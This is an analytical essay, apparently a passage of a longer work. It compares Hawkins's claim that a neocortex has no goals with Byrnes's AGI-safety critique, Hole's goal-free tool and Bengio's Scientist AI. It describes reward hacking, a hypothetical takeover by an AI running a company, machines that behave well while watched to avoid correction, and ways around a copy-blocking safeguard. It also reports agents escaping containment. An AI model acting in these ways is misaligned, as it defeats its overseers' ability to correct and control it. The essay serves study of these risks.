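Byrnes shows why the problem is hard by turning Hawkins's story about the tigers into a design for a machine. An artificial neocortex proposes plans, and a second component, which Byrnes calls the Judge, approves or vetoes them, as the old brain does in the story. He then asks what programmers should put inside the Judge so that a robot will want to build infrastructure for a Mars colony.

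A Judge that could understand what a colony was would be another intelligent model of the world, and on Hawkins's premise it would have no motives until somebody gave it some. It would need a Judge of its own, and so on without end. Byrnes therefore supposes that the Judge is a fairly simple program written by people. It receives patterns of activity from the neocortex and scores each one without understanding what it represents.

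Suppose the robot needs a machine to make oxygen for the colony. The machine needs a gear, the gear needs a lubricant, and there is none. The neocortex has to generate ways to get some, and the Judge has to score the promising ideas above the useless ones. But the Judge starts with only a high score for the colony, if the programmers have managed even that, and nothing about lubricants.

Byrnes proposes that the Judge pass value backwards along the chain. When the neocortex imagines the oxygen machine helping to bring about the colony, the Judge records that the pattern for "oxygen machine" is probably good too. It can then do the same for the gear and eventually for the lubricant. Byrnes thinks the human brain does something very similar.

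A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let the colony have a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0, and let the Judge close half the gap between one step and the next whenever the neocortex connects them:

new score = old score + ½ × (score of the next step − old score)

The first pass gives the oxygen machine a score of 0.5, the gear 0.25 and the lubricant 0.125. If the neocortex keeps going over the plan, all three scores climb towards 1. This is a simple version of temporal difference learning. Real algorithms of this kind also take account of the rewards that actually arrive. But even the simple version lets the robot look for lubricant intelligently, although no programmer mentioned lubricant and the Judge has no information about what it is for.

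Hawkins could hardly object to this mechanism, because his Mars robots need something like it to repair their own tools. It also makes his third premise less comforting. The designers choose the Judge's initial rule, but the robot learns most of the scores that guide it from hour to hour, and nobody has checked those learned scores individually.

Instead of a simple program, the Judge could be a neural network that learns to recognise good and bad plans without needing motives of its own. Byrnes is open to this idea but asks how anyone would train it. The designers might show it 5,000 examples of a machine cooperating with its operators and 5,000 of a machine resisting them, and then they would have to hope that it also judged correctly in situations nobody had thought to include. A learned Judge would avoid the endless series of Judges, but its designers would still need a reliable way to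 specify what they want.

### When the reward is wrong

Byrnes distinguishes two ways the Judge might lead the machine astray. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, he defines outer alignment as a match between the designers' intentions and the code that assigns rewards. Outer misalignment is therefore a fault in the reward code itself, even if the machine learns perfectly what that code rewards.

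Byrnes's example is a machine that runs a company. The shareholders sue, and their lawyers insist that the machine's Judge should approve only of a higher share price. The machine makes good business decisions for a year or two. As it keeps learning, it discovers that it could raise the price much further by hacking into the stock exchange, and that people would then try to restore the exchange's computers, so it prepares to stop them. The story goes on to include secret copies of the machine, an engineered virus, and hijacked military robots that hunt the survivors.

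Hawkins's fifth premise directly challenges the later parts of the story, which require many things to go right for the machine. The beginning requires much less. A rising share price is a fair sign of good management as long as good management is the easiest way to raise it. Once the machine has an easier way, the same reward favours fraud. Hawkins assured Harris that people don't put bad things into machines, but that doesn't answer this objection, since nobody in the story put in anything that looked bad at the time.

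The general principle is Goodhart's law: pursuing a measure of something is very different from pursuing the thing itself. Byrnes gives the traditional example of a Soviet factory that earned bonuses for the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, and so made huge numbers of tiny ones. AI researchers have had similar surprises. One program learned to survive forever at Tetris by pausing the game. An automated search for programs that could label images found one that worked out the labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive. These are real cases of outer misalignment, although they were harmless and the researchers could try again.

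Byrnes agrees that a sensible designer would choose something better than the share price, but asks how the designer would write it in code. Even if a team had a 700-page book on how an AGI ought to behave, he says, nobody has any idea how to turn it into a program that gives out the right rewards. The team could install a button and press it whenever the machine behaved well, but the machine might learn to value the button presses, which it could get by threatening whoever was in charge of the button.

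It also would not be enough for the machine to understand what its designers meant, just as it was not enough for the AI at the dam. Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens arrive and announce that they created humanity but made a mistake, and that people were supposed to eat their children. They ask everyone to line up to have their genes corrected. Even if the aliens could prove all this, people would understand their creators' intention perfectly and still refuse to adopt it.

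### When the learning is wrong

Even a perfect reward might not produce the right goals. The machine chooses plans using learned scores, which are guesses about how much reward each plan will bring. Inner misalignment occurs when those guesses are wrong. For example, the robot on Mars might switch to a gear that needs no lubricant but go on hoarding lubricant because hoarding still has a high score from earlier. More experience may correct a harmless mistake like this one, but it would come too late for a plan that does its damage the first time the robot tries it.

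Rewards are also ambiguous. Suppose the designers penalise a machine whenever they catch it lying. Byrnes points out that the penalties fit the lessons "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" equally well. The two lessons lead to different behaviour only when the machine has a chance to lie undetected. The learner can also credit or blame the wrong thing. If Tessa punches someone, they may mistake her for her identical twin and become nervous around the twin.

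Byrnes's favourite example of inner misalignment is Hawkins himself. Hawkins's old brain evolved to steer him towards survival and reproduction, but *A Thousand Brains* has a section called "How the Neocortex Can Thwart the Old Brain". Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins cheerfully plans to defeat his own motivation system, yet is baffled by the idea that similar systems in machines might go wrong.

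The example also exposes a tension in the book. Hawkins writes in chapter 10 that the neocortex learns a model "which by itself has no goals or values". In chapter 16 he writes that "we", meaning the model of ourselves in the neocortex, can imagine a better future but are stuck in a body under the control of "an ignorant brute, the old brain". Byrnes replies that a model with no values would not long for a better future or plot against the brainstem. He suspects Hawkins of assigning the motives he approves of, such as curiosity about the universe, to the neocortex, and those he doesn't, such as hunger and lust, to the old brain.

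Byrnes thinks every human motive, including the ones people are proud of, ultimately comes from the steering subsystem. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, his summary of the 2026 revisions, defends this with the example of MuZero, a program that learns to play games by building a model of them and seeking reward. If a programmer set its reward to zero in every situation, Byrnes writes, it would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. He adds that researchers have found cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, and others that control aggression.

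MuZero is a single algorithm, so it can't establish how a human brain works. But Hawkins's argument has a problem on either account of the brain. If the neocortex has noble aims of its own, then a model of the world can generate goals, and his second premise is false. If those aims grew out of the old brain's rewards, then a learner can come to work against the system that trained it. His third premise assumes that designers can be sure a machine will have the goals they tried to give it, and in that case they can't be.

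A defender of Hawkins might say that a person who refuses a slice of cake is only weighing one drive against another, such as the wish for health against the wish for sugar. That is probably right, and it makes the example less striking. But the problem remains, because nobody decided in advance which drive would prevail, and a machine with several rewards could have similar conflicts.

Byrnes doesn't treat outer and inner misalignment as separate faults with separate repairs. Suppose a machine's scores predicted its future rewards perfectly. A plan to break into the Judge and set the reward as high as possible would then score very well, and the machine would carry it out. The designers would prefer the machine to underestimate the plan's reward, even though a wrong prediction of reward is what inner misalignment means. They need the learned goals to match their intentions, and a perfect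 match with the reward code could take the machine further from those intentions.

### Why an interlock is not a brake

Hawkins would reply that engineers can add safeguards, as they did when they gave his car automatic brakes. Byrnes favours safeguards but thinks the comparison with a car is misleading. He considers a safeguard that Hawkins would presumably welcome, a module that prevents an intelligent machine from copying itself, perhaps by detecting and blocking any attempt to copy its software.

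This module has the same limitation as the Judge. If it is a simple program, it can recognise only the methods of copying that its programmers thought of, and a module that understood the world well enough to recognise every possible method would itself be an intelligent system that needed motives. The machine is much more intelligent than the module, and if it has some reason to copy itself, perhaps just that two robots would finish the colony sooner than one, it will treat the module as an obstacle and look for a way around it.

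Automatic brakes have to cope with rain, darkness and careless pedestrians, but the rest of the car is not searching for a way to defeat them. Engineers can therefore test the brakes in a thousand situations and expect similar results in the next thousand. Tests of the copying module are less informative, because a machine that fails to get past it in one test may learn enough to succeed later.

Byrnes still thinks the module is worth having. It would be most useful in the machine's "early childhood", when it might do something dangerous by accident. After that, he sees two possibilities. Engineers could try to make the barrier unbreakable, with air-tight boxes, Faraday cages to block radio signals, and laser interlocks. He concedes that this could work. Or they could give the machine motives that made it approve of the safeguard, so that it would go out of its way to repair the module if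 it broke. The second possibility is much more attractive for a robot that has to move about and build things, but it brings back the problem of installing motives.

### Why Byrnes expects alien motives

Hawkins often reassures people that intelligent machines will not be like humans. Byrnes agrees that they probably won't be, and this is one of his worries. He sorts the possible contents of a steering subsystem into three categories: those that general intelligence requires, everything else in the human version, and anything a programmer might invent.

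Curiosity is probably one of the requirements. An AGI that already knew a lot could seek out information because it had found this useful, but a machine that starts with no knowledge can't have discovered that yet. Byrnes therefore expects it to need a built-in reward for exploring. It may also need something that directs its attention to people, language and technology, because with curiosity alone it might spend all its time finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds.

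The rest of the human steering subsystem includes hunger, pain, the fear of spiders, and the social instincts that Byrnes believes lie behind love, guilt, loyalty and the desire to be fair. He argues that intelligence does not require these social instincts, and points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand science, make elaborate plans and answer ethical questions correctly without being moved by ethics. He bases this partly on knowing a couple of such people, and he thinks even they have some social instincts. The example still fits Hawkins's premise well, because it shows intelligence without some ordinary human motives. But the missing motives are the ones that restrain people from hurting each other, and an engineer who leaves out the old brain to get rid of aggression also leaves out those restraints.

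The remaining category covers drives that no animal has had, such as a drive to increase the balance of a particular bank account or to invent a better solar cell. Byrnes says that if someone forced a machine learning researcher to build an AI that made money, the reward function would surely involve the bank balance. He thinks this would work for a while, then fail catastrophically once the AI could borrow the money or hack into the bank.

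Byrnes expects developers to combine the requirements for intelligence with invented drives of this sort, because that is the quickest way to build a machine that does impressive things. They don't need to know how compassion works in the brain to reach AGI, and nobody currently knows. They may not try to add compassion until they already have powerful machines, and they may fail. So he concludes that machines will have radically non-human motives by default if the field continues as it does now.

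That is a forecast about researchers building brain-like machines, and better habits could prove it wrong. Chatbots often follow instructions sensibly, which Byrnes attributes to training in which language models imitate human writing. He does not expect this to carry over to systems that learn mainly from reward. If he is right, chatbots offer little reassurance that developers can avoid Goodhart's law in a robot with a Judge, and developers who rely more heavily on reward to train language models will lose some of the benefit there too. Hawkins also distinguishes chatbots from the machines he has in mind. He told Sima in *'AI will not destroy humanity'* that chatbots know only the statistics of text, and he repeated that AI "will not turn on us".

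### Solving the problems as they come

Hawkins's best answer is that Byrnes has listed engineering problems, and that engineers solve such problems as they build. The early machines will be weak. When one of them learns the wrong lesson from its reward, it will do something silly, and its makers will switch it off and change the design. They will also understand rewards far better once they have a working artificial neocortex to experiment on. On this view, it is too early to ask for the Judge's code in 2021, or even in 2026.

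Byrnes acknowledges that much of AI has progressed this way. Researchers train a system, see what it does, and adjust the reward or the training environment if they don't like the result. For example, an AI playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners piled up points by spinning in circles while on fire. Its makers could respond by rewarding it for passing waypoints along the course. Byrnes calls this process "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working for some time.

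He thinks the debugging loop will stop working when machines become good enough at planning to take their programmers into account. A machine that expects its programmers to change its goals might behave well while they are watching, so that they see nothing to correct. Machines may or may not resist correction, but the loop relies on them not doing so, and on the first serious failure being small enough to survive.

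Byrnes also objects that people may solve the problems in the wrong order. The steering a machine needs to become intelligent may be quite easy to build. Researchers have studied artificial curiosity for years, and a program that detects human speech is trivial to write with existing tools. He thinks a competent researcher might get this part right after a couple of tries, or might find it very hard. The steering that would make the machine care about people is an unsolved problem, and he thinks further work on the details of the cortex will hardly help. A company could therefore have a capable and profitable machine well before it had a safe one. Byrnes would like researchers to work on motives first, as Enrico Fermi devised control rods before building the first nuclear reactor.

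Hawkins could fairly point out that Fermi knew a lot about the reactor he was going to build, while nobody yet has the full design of an artificial neocortex, so some of the work on its motives may have to wait. But if the design is still too uncertain for engineers to write the Judge, Hawkins can't claim to know how the finished machine will behave.

Byrnes does not claim that disaster is certain, and he doesn't think a machine's motives have to be exactly right. It might be enough for the machine to want people to stay informed, in control and able to turn it off. Hawkins expects designers to provide something similar, a willingness to accept later requests. Byrnes lists a drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants as one option for programmers, but notes that no one knows how to implement it.

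## Proposals to build the predictor and leave the goals out

If nobody knows how to give a machine good motives, engineers could give it none and use it only for what it knows. A navigation app that lists the routes to a town does less than a car that picks one and drives there, but it is still useful, and nobody has to teach it what matters in driving. Researchers use the term *tool AI* for a system that answers questions or makes predictions without pursuing goals in the world, and often use *oracle* for one that only answers questions.

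Early research on oracles was mostly about how to confine a superintelligence, once it was built, so that it could only answer questions. Two more recent proposals aim for a machine that would have no goals to pursue if it got out. Kjell Jørgen Hole builds on Hawkins's theory of the neocortex, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues start from machine learning. Hole and Bengio's group both accept that a machine can be intelligent without goals, and think people will get such a machine only if they deliberately design it that way.

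### Hole's two premises

Hole (2024), in *Tools with general AI and no existential risk*, writes that Hawkins has "claimed, but not fully argued" that an isolated neocortex creates no goals. Hole tries to supply the argument, but he is more worried than Hawkins about other designs. He accepts Bostrom's warning about agents, which break their goals into subgoals. Because an agent can achieve nothing while it is off, "stay alive" comes up so often as a subgoal that it becomes permanent. Hole therefore wants a machine that cannot form such subgoals.

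His argument has two premises:

1. Emotions originate outside the neocortex.
2. The neocortex needs emotions to create goals.

If both are true, a neocortex without the rest of the brain has no emotions and so creates no goals.

Hole bases his claim about where emotions originate on the work of Jaak Panksepp, the neuroscientist who developed affective neuroscience, the study of emotions in the brain. Panksepp described seven basic emotions, which he wrote in capitals: SEEKING, LUST, RAGE, FEAR, PANIC, CARE and PLAY. Researchers can reproduce them by stimulating structures deep in the brain, and experiments suggest that all mammals have them. Since the neocortex varies greatly between mammals, Hole infers that the basic emotions evolved before the neocortex had fully developed. People also have social emotions such as shame and compassion, which Hole says the brain learns by combining the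 basic ones with experience and reflection. The neocortex presumably takes part in that learning, so his evidence is stronger for hunger and fear than for the emotions behind a career or a political cause.

Hole admits that his support for the other premise is only indirect, because nobody knows exactly where and how emotions arise below the neocortex. He argues that animals cannot reach bodily goals without emotions, which suggests to him that emotions also generate those goals. But something can be necessary for reaching a goal without generating it, as petrol is for driving to a town. He also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who made disastrous decisions or none at all after brain damage dulled their emotions but left their intellect largely intact.

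Hole then describes three experiences in virtual reality. A spectator stands beside a climber who is crossing an overhang without ropes, and feels both fascination and dread. A gamer is elated at winning battles. Both want to carry on, but each then enters a virtual meditation space, calms down and loses the desire. A third person means to enjoy a roller coaster to the end, but starts to feel sick and pulls off the goggles. Hole calls these experiences experiments, though he reports no participants or measurements, and he invites readers to try more.

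The stories are believable and illustrate how emotions can sustain, remove or replace a goal, but they do not show that only emotions can. The person on the roller coaster might also have stopped after remembering a train to catch. Hole could reply that the wish to catch the train must come from some emotion, but that would assume what he is trying to prove.

Hole sees part of this gap. He notes that a set of emotions may be enough to produce a goal without being necessary, since a different set might produce the same goal. To show that at least one emotion is always necessary, he switches to a statement he considers equivalent, that a neocortex isolated from emotion has no goals. But this is the conclusion his premises were supposed to establish. He supports it mainly with Hawkins's account of reference frames, including the comparison with a map, so the argument he set out to complete still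 depends on Hawkins's analogy.

Hole also has to explain how a neocortex can plan without subgoals. He says it moves from one location to another in a reference frame, and the information at each location determines the next step. He calls what it finds along the way partial results rather than subgoals, because the neocortex did not define them in advance. This account fits someone feeling their way through a maze, but not Hawkins's robot on Mars, which works out what kind of object it needs before it finds the nail clipper. The choice of word also doesn't affect the danger, because if staying switched on would help a machine finish its work, it would help just as much if it were called a partial result.

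A better idea in Hole's account is that the steps are temporary, since they serve no purpose once the tool has answered the question. That would be more reassuring if the question took a minute to answer than if it took a year.

### A tool with two permanent goals

Hole's proposed tool has two permanent goals, to acquire knowledge about the world and to answer users' questions. He places the machinery for both goals inside the tool but outside its artificial neocortex.

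The machinery is simple. A novelty detector, perhaps made of counters attached to the tool's sensory and motor experiences, would provide a kind of curiosity. Another component would check whether the tool's predictions were improving and move it on from tasks it could not learn. A timer could make it give up on a question. Hole leaves out the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the other structures that bring emotion to the neocortex. When the tool was unsure what its users preferred, it would ask them, so their emotions would do part of what the old brain does in a person.

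Each tool would spend years learning a single field, such as medicine or law, from human experts. It would have no access to the world's production and transport systems. People would evaluate its answers and oversee how they were put into practice.

In Byrnes's terms, Hole has designed a small steering subsystem, and he has chosen the part that Byrnes thinks may be easiest to build. The timer, the narrow training and the lack of access to factories would reduce the danger even if Hole were wrong about emotions. But the goal of acquiring knowledge never ends, and the tool would pursue it with moving parts as well as sensors. By Hole's own reasoning about agents, staying switched on would help the machine pursue this goal, because it cannot learn while it is off. He avoids this conclusion only by claiming that an artificial neocortex never forms subgoals.

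Hole then concedes that tools may learn undesirable "unintentional" goals from their teachers, and that repeated testing may not detect all of them before people start to rely on the tools. This is hard to reconcile with his argument, because the tools have no emotions. If a machine without emotions can learn a goal from a teacher, then a neocortex does not need emotions of its own to acquire one. He could answer that such a goal comes from a person, so the neocortex did not create it. His premise would then hold as worded, but the tool would still have a goal that nobody meant to give it.

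Hole considers the risk acceptable while the tools are immature, because they are not very intelligent and experts supervise them. For mature tools he recommends *antifragile* systems, which learn from small failures much as the immune system grows stronger through exposure to germs. Experts would regularly ask malicious questions, alter data and cause faults in the working system to see how the tools coped. Such testing would probably expose many ordinary faults, but it would be less reliable against a tool whose unintended goal gave it a reason to behave well during tests.

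### The Scientist AI

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind current AI. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit, in response to what it called evidence that leading AI models were developing deception and self-preservation (LawZero, 2025). It has since received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Its main project is the Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

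Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, which are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but can hardly act on the world. They argue that a machine needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would remove most of the danger. Their Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would output only probabilities, which limits its affordances, and its designers would try to give it no goals.

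Their definition of a goal is more exact than Hawkins's. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed. An image classifier trained only to fit the evidence is not, but it acquires a preference if its designers give one class twice as much weight as another. By this standard, a single number in the training code can give a machine a preference, and that number is much easier to overlook than an artificial amygdala.

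Bengio and colleagues fear machines with goals because instrumental convergence could bring them into conflict with people, even without malice. They think current training methods produce unintended goals in two ways. Training by reward favours whatever behaviour brings the reward, and training on human writing teaches a machine to imitate people, who have goals of their own. Hawkins expects a machine not to care about survival because it did not evolve, but Bengio is concerned that it may learn to care by imitating people, who did evolve.

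The Scientist AI has two main components. A *world model* proposes theories about what caused the observed data, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions. Hawkins assigns both jobs to the neocortex, so this division differs from his. The components are separate because a description of how something works can be much simpler than the answers to questions about it. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but no computer can work out perfect play. A machine that has learned the rules can generate any number of practice games, so it needs less data from the outside world.

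The world model weighs theories by Bayes' rule, with a preference for short ones:

weight of a theory ∝ 2<sup>−length in bits</sup> × probability of the data if the theory is true

A theory that takes ten more bits to state starts with a weight 1,024 times smaller. The inference machine answers a question by taking the weighted average of the theories' predictions. Suppose two equally simple theories fit a new drug's trial results equally well, but one predicts a 30 percent chance of liver damage and the other predicts none. A conventionally trained neural network might settle on either theory. The Scientist AI should report a 15 percent chance, so a doctor would know that the question is still open.

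No computer can list every possible theory, so the inference machine has to approximate this average with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would bring the approximation closer to the one correct probability, so the machine would become safer as it became more capable. They see evidence that current systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception as they grow more capable.

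Science also requires experiments. The Scientist AI would estimate how much each possible experiment could reduce its uncertainty, and people could then carry out the informative ones. It would learn from a fixed collection of data rather than by moving a sensor, so it would not meet Hawkins's criterion for intelligence. Bengio and colleagues regard this isolation from the world as one of its main safety features.

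### Training a disinterested predictor

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of how to keep goals out of a predictor. They call the predictor disinterested because it has no stake in the effects of its predictions.

These proposals begin with the training data. If someone writes that the Earth is flat, a program would record that this author made this claim on this date, and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether the claim was true. The program would likewise record "I don't want to die" as a fact about the person who wrote it, for the predictor to explain. A language model trained to continue the same sentence learns to write like someone who is afraid of death.

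They also require *consequence invariance*, meaning that training must never favour a predictor because of what its answers cause. Suppose an election forecast influences voters. If engineers released several versions of the predictor and kept the most accurate one, they might be selecting forecasts that made themselves come true. Under consequence invariance, they train each version on fixed data and do not use results from after its release to choose between versions. The predictor may still estimate how its forecast would affect the election.

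When the system has to do something, such as search a database, it uses separate program code that people can read and audit. This code includes a guardrail, which withholds an answer if giving it would add too much risk:

added risk = log-odds of harm if the system answers − log-odds of harm if it does not

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1 to 2 percent, the added risk measured in log-odds is about 0.7, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

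The guardrail partly answers Byrnes's objection that a Judge able to understand plans would need motives of its own. The predictor handles the understanding by estimating the probability of harm, and the decision is a simple comparison. People still have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition in which a machine could find no loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they think the guardrail can work with an imperfect definition.

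Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would add more than an agreed amount of risk even behind the guardrail:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If randomly initialised predictors were sorted into groups with similar scores on the training objective, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

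Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail must misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If one predictor in a hundred made any particular error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They add that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. A single mistaken belief, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. They also acknowledge that nobody can directly compute *R* or *C* in practice. Researchers could refute a low estimate of *R* by finding many dangerous predictors, but a failed search would not prove the estimate correct.

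LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor. Much of the engineering remains to be done. The paper lists requirements for the program that rewrites the training data but does not provide the program. In July 2026 LawZero announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. Like Hawkins, Bengio is predicting how a machine will behave before anyone has finished building it, but he and his colleagues have stated their assumptions in a form that others can test.

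### How much time there is

Hawkins and Bengio disagree about how urgently people need to act. Hawkins sees no existential threat from the machines themselves, so he can leave safeguards to the engineers who will one day build the machines.

Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that when a harm could be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is, people should evaluate the risk before they take it. They want to train the full Scientist AI from scratch. While developing it, they would also adapt existing language models into a rougher guardrail that could be ready sooner, in case time is short.

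Events in 2026 made Bengio more alarmed. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and worked together towards goals nobody had specified. Hawkins could fairly reply that those agents were not modelled on the neocortex, but the incidents are still evidence against any general assurance that machines will have only the goals people put into them.

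In an open letter to researchers at the leading AI companies, Bengio (2026) admits he once believed that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote and that others would fix them in time. He now attributes this belief to motivated reasoning. Hawkins is similarly confident in future engineers, although the similarity alone does not make him wrong.

### Who has to do what

According to Hawkins, keeping a machine free of unwanted goals mostly requires that designers not add them and never let the machine replicate itself.

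Hole's proposal requires more people to cooperate, for as long as a tool is in use. Designers must keep the tool's two permanent goals as they are and must not later update it so that it can create goals. Teachers must retrain it or shut it down if it behaves badly. After that, experts must keep testing it, and users must state their preferences and check its answers. Hole concludes that the tools pose no existential risk, but explicitly on the condition that designers leave the goals alone.

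Engineers building the Scientist AI have to keep the effects of its answers out of its training, even if using them would make a more attractive product. But engineers cannot keep goals out by themselves, because a user could turn the finished predictor into an agent without retraining it, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025. The user would ask what an agent should do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A short program could repeat these steps indefinitely. The predictor would still have no preference about the outcome, but the system as a whole would pursue a goal.

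The same trick would work with Hole's tool or with Hawkins's artificial neocortex, since a machine that can describe how to reach any goal can guide a user who keeps asking for the next step. A guardrail could block dangerous requests, but someone with a complete copy of the system might remove it. Bengio and colleagues therefore call for legislation and international treaties as well as technical safeguards. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026; hereafter *AI Safety*) also places the Scientist AI within a wider system of independent verification and operational controls. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

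Bengio has also called the commercial pressure to automate work "irresistible", and he intends to go beyond a predictor. In *Introducing LawZero*, he writes that he hopes to find out whether a predictor could become the foundation for safe agents, and LawZero says it is already working on agentic extensions.

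## Does the brain divide into a goal-free modeller and a source of drives?

Bengio's predictor would lack goals because of how engineers train it, so his case doesn't depend on how the brain works. Hawkins and Hole rely on the brain much more. Their view that the neocortex models the world and that motives come from elsewhere combines an anatomical claim with a functional one. The anatomical claim is that evolution laid a new, intelligent layer over an old brain full of instincts. The functional claim is that the brain contains a general learner, and that innate signals from other circuits determine what it learns to pursue. The first is false in its best-known form. The second has much better support, though the evidence does not support the idea that the neocortex is as free of goals as a map.

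### New layers over old

The anatomical claim is popular because of the *triune brain*, a theory that the neuroscientist Paul MacLean and the astronomer Carl Sagan spread in the 1960s and 1970s. It divides the human brain into three layers. The innermost is a reptilian brain, which includes the basal ganglia, deep structures that help select actions. A limbic system for emotion surrounds it, and the neocortex is the outermost layer. According to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*, MacLean came to regard the layers as three semi-independent brains, each with its own intelligence, memory and subjective experience.

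The layers did not appear in that order. In *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (2019), the neuroscientist Paul Cisek concludes that almost all the basic pieces of a mammal's brain existed half a billion years ago. He reconstructs how the vertebrate brain evolved, partly by comparing living species. Lampreys are jawless fish whose ancestors split from ours about 520 million years ago, and their basal ganglia match those of other vertebrates in every detail researchers have studied. Lampreys also have a pallium, the region from which the neocortex later evolved. Part of it contains a map of the visual field, and electrically stimulating another part produces a wide range of movements.

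Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) report in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* that neurobiologists discredited the layered account long ago, although psychology textbooks still repeat it. Hawkins told Kawasaki that "reptilian brain" was a bit of a misnomer and had fallen out of favour, perhaps because it was "a little non-PC", but he then described a reptile's brain as much like a human one without a proper neocortex. The objection is factual, however, because reptiles have a pallium of their own, and Font points out in *Reptiles* that their brains have the same major subdivisions as those of other vertebrates.

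Mammals expanded their pallium in an unusual way. Cisek suggests that this was easy because sensory fibres enter the mammalian pallium at right angles to its surface, forming columns that evolution could duplicate without much extra wiring. In birds and reptiles, the fibres run along the surface. Cisek's account fits Mountcastle's idea that the neocortex grew by copying columns. Hawkins can therefore give up the idea of a new brain layered over an old one and still keep the columns, the part of his theory he cares about most.

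Birds are a harder case for Hawkins, because they are clever without a neocortex. Ravens plan ahead, and crows count and use tools. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) that a bird with a ten-gram brain can do much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain. Birds have clusters of neurons where mammals have layers, and researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether the two arrangements come from a common ancestor.

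Two studies in the journal *Science* addressed this question in February 2025. Fernando García-Moreno's team followed developing neurons in chicken, mouse and gecko embryos, partly by sequencing the RNA in individual cells to identify each cell's type. The adult circuits of birds and mammals were very similar, but the embryos built them at different times, in different orders and in different regions. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) compared a detailed atlas of the chicken pallium with those of other animals and found similar circuits made from different types of neuron.

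Both results suggest that birds and mammals evolved their circuits for complex thought independently. But a third study found that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence how these regions develop, and Quanta Magazine reports that Güntürkün still sees the findings as closer to the idea that both groups inherited the circuits from a common ancestor.

If intelligence evolved twice, the neocortex is at most the organ of intelligence in mammals. Hawkins could easily accept this, since he defines intelligence by what a system learns and how, not by its tissue. The separate evolution of similar circuits in two lineages might even encourage someone looking for a general design. But these studies compared cells and circuits, and did not test whether the pallium of a bird or a mammal has motives of its own.

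### A learner older than mammals

Byrnes rejects the idea that the brain evolved in layers, but keeps the claim that one part learns and another steers it. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he calls the triune theory "rubbish" and sees no need for Hawkins's labels "old" and "new". He thinks the earliest vertebrates already had a simple learner in the pallium, steered by a simple brainstem and hypothalamus. He sees a similar arrangement in fruit flies, whose smell signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which he compares to the steering side. On this view, the learner and its steering have evolved side by side for hundreds of millions of years.

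Byrnes supports this with figures for the telencephalon, which consists mostly of the cortex or pallium and a large part of the basal ganglia. It makes up 87 percent of brain volume in humans, 79 percent in chimpanzees, 77 percent in certain parrots, 51 percent in chickens, 45 percent in crocodiles and 22 percent in frogs. He infers that recognisably intelligent, flexible behaviour requires a greatly enlarged learning subsystem.

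The figures fit that conclusion. They also count against the picture of a crocodile's brain as a human brain without the top layer, since the telencephalon already makes up nearly half of it. But relative volume is a crude measure. Parrots are within two percentage points of chimpanzees, though their brains are far smaller, and the modest gap between chimpanzees and humans hardly accounts for the difference in what they can learn. Researchers also can't tell from the percentages whether the telencephalon contains only knowledge or motives as well. To find out, they have to interfere with the brain or record from it.

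### Behaviour without a cortex

If drives come from outside the neocortex, an animal that loses its cortex should become less capable but still want things. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, reviews experiments in which surgeons removed the cerebral cortex of rats, either soon after birth or in adulthood. Once the rats had recovered, a casual observer would not have noticed anything wrong with them in an ordinary cage. They groomed, swam, climbed, ate and defended themselves. They mated successfully with normal partners, though some of their mating movements were abnormal or missing. Females that had lost their cortex at birth raised their own pups. The rats did as well as intact ones on several learning tests.

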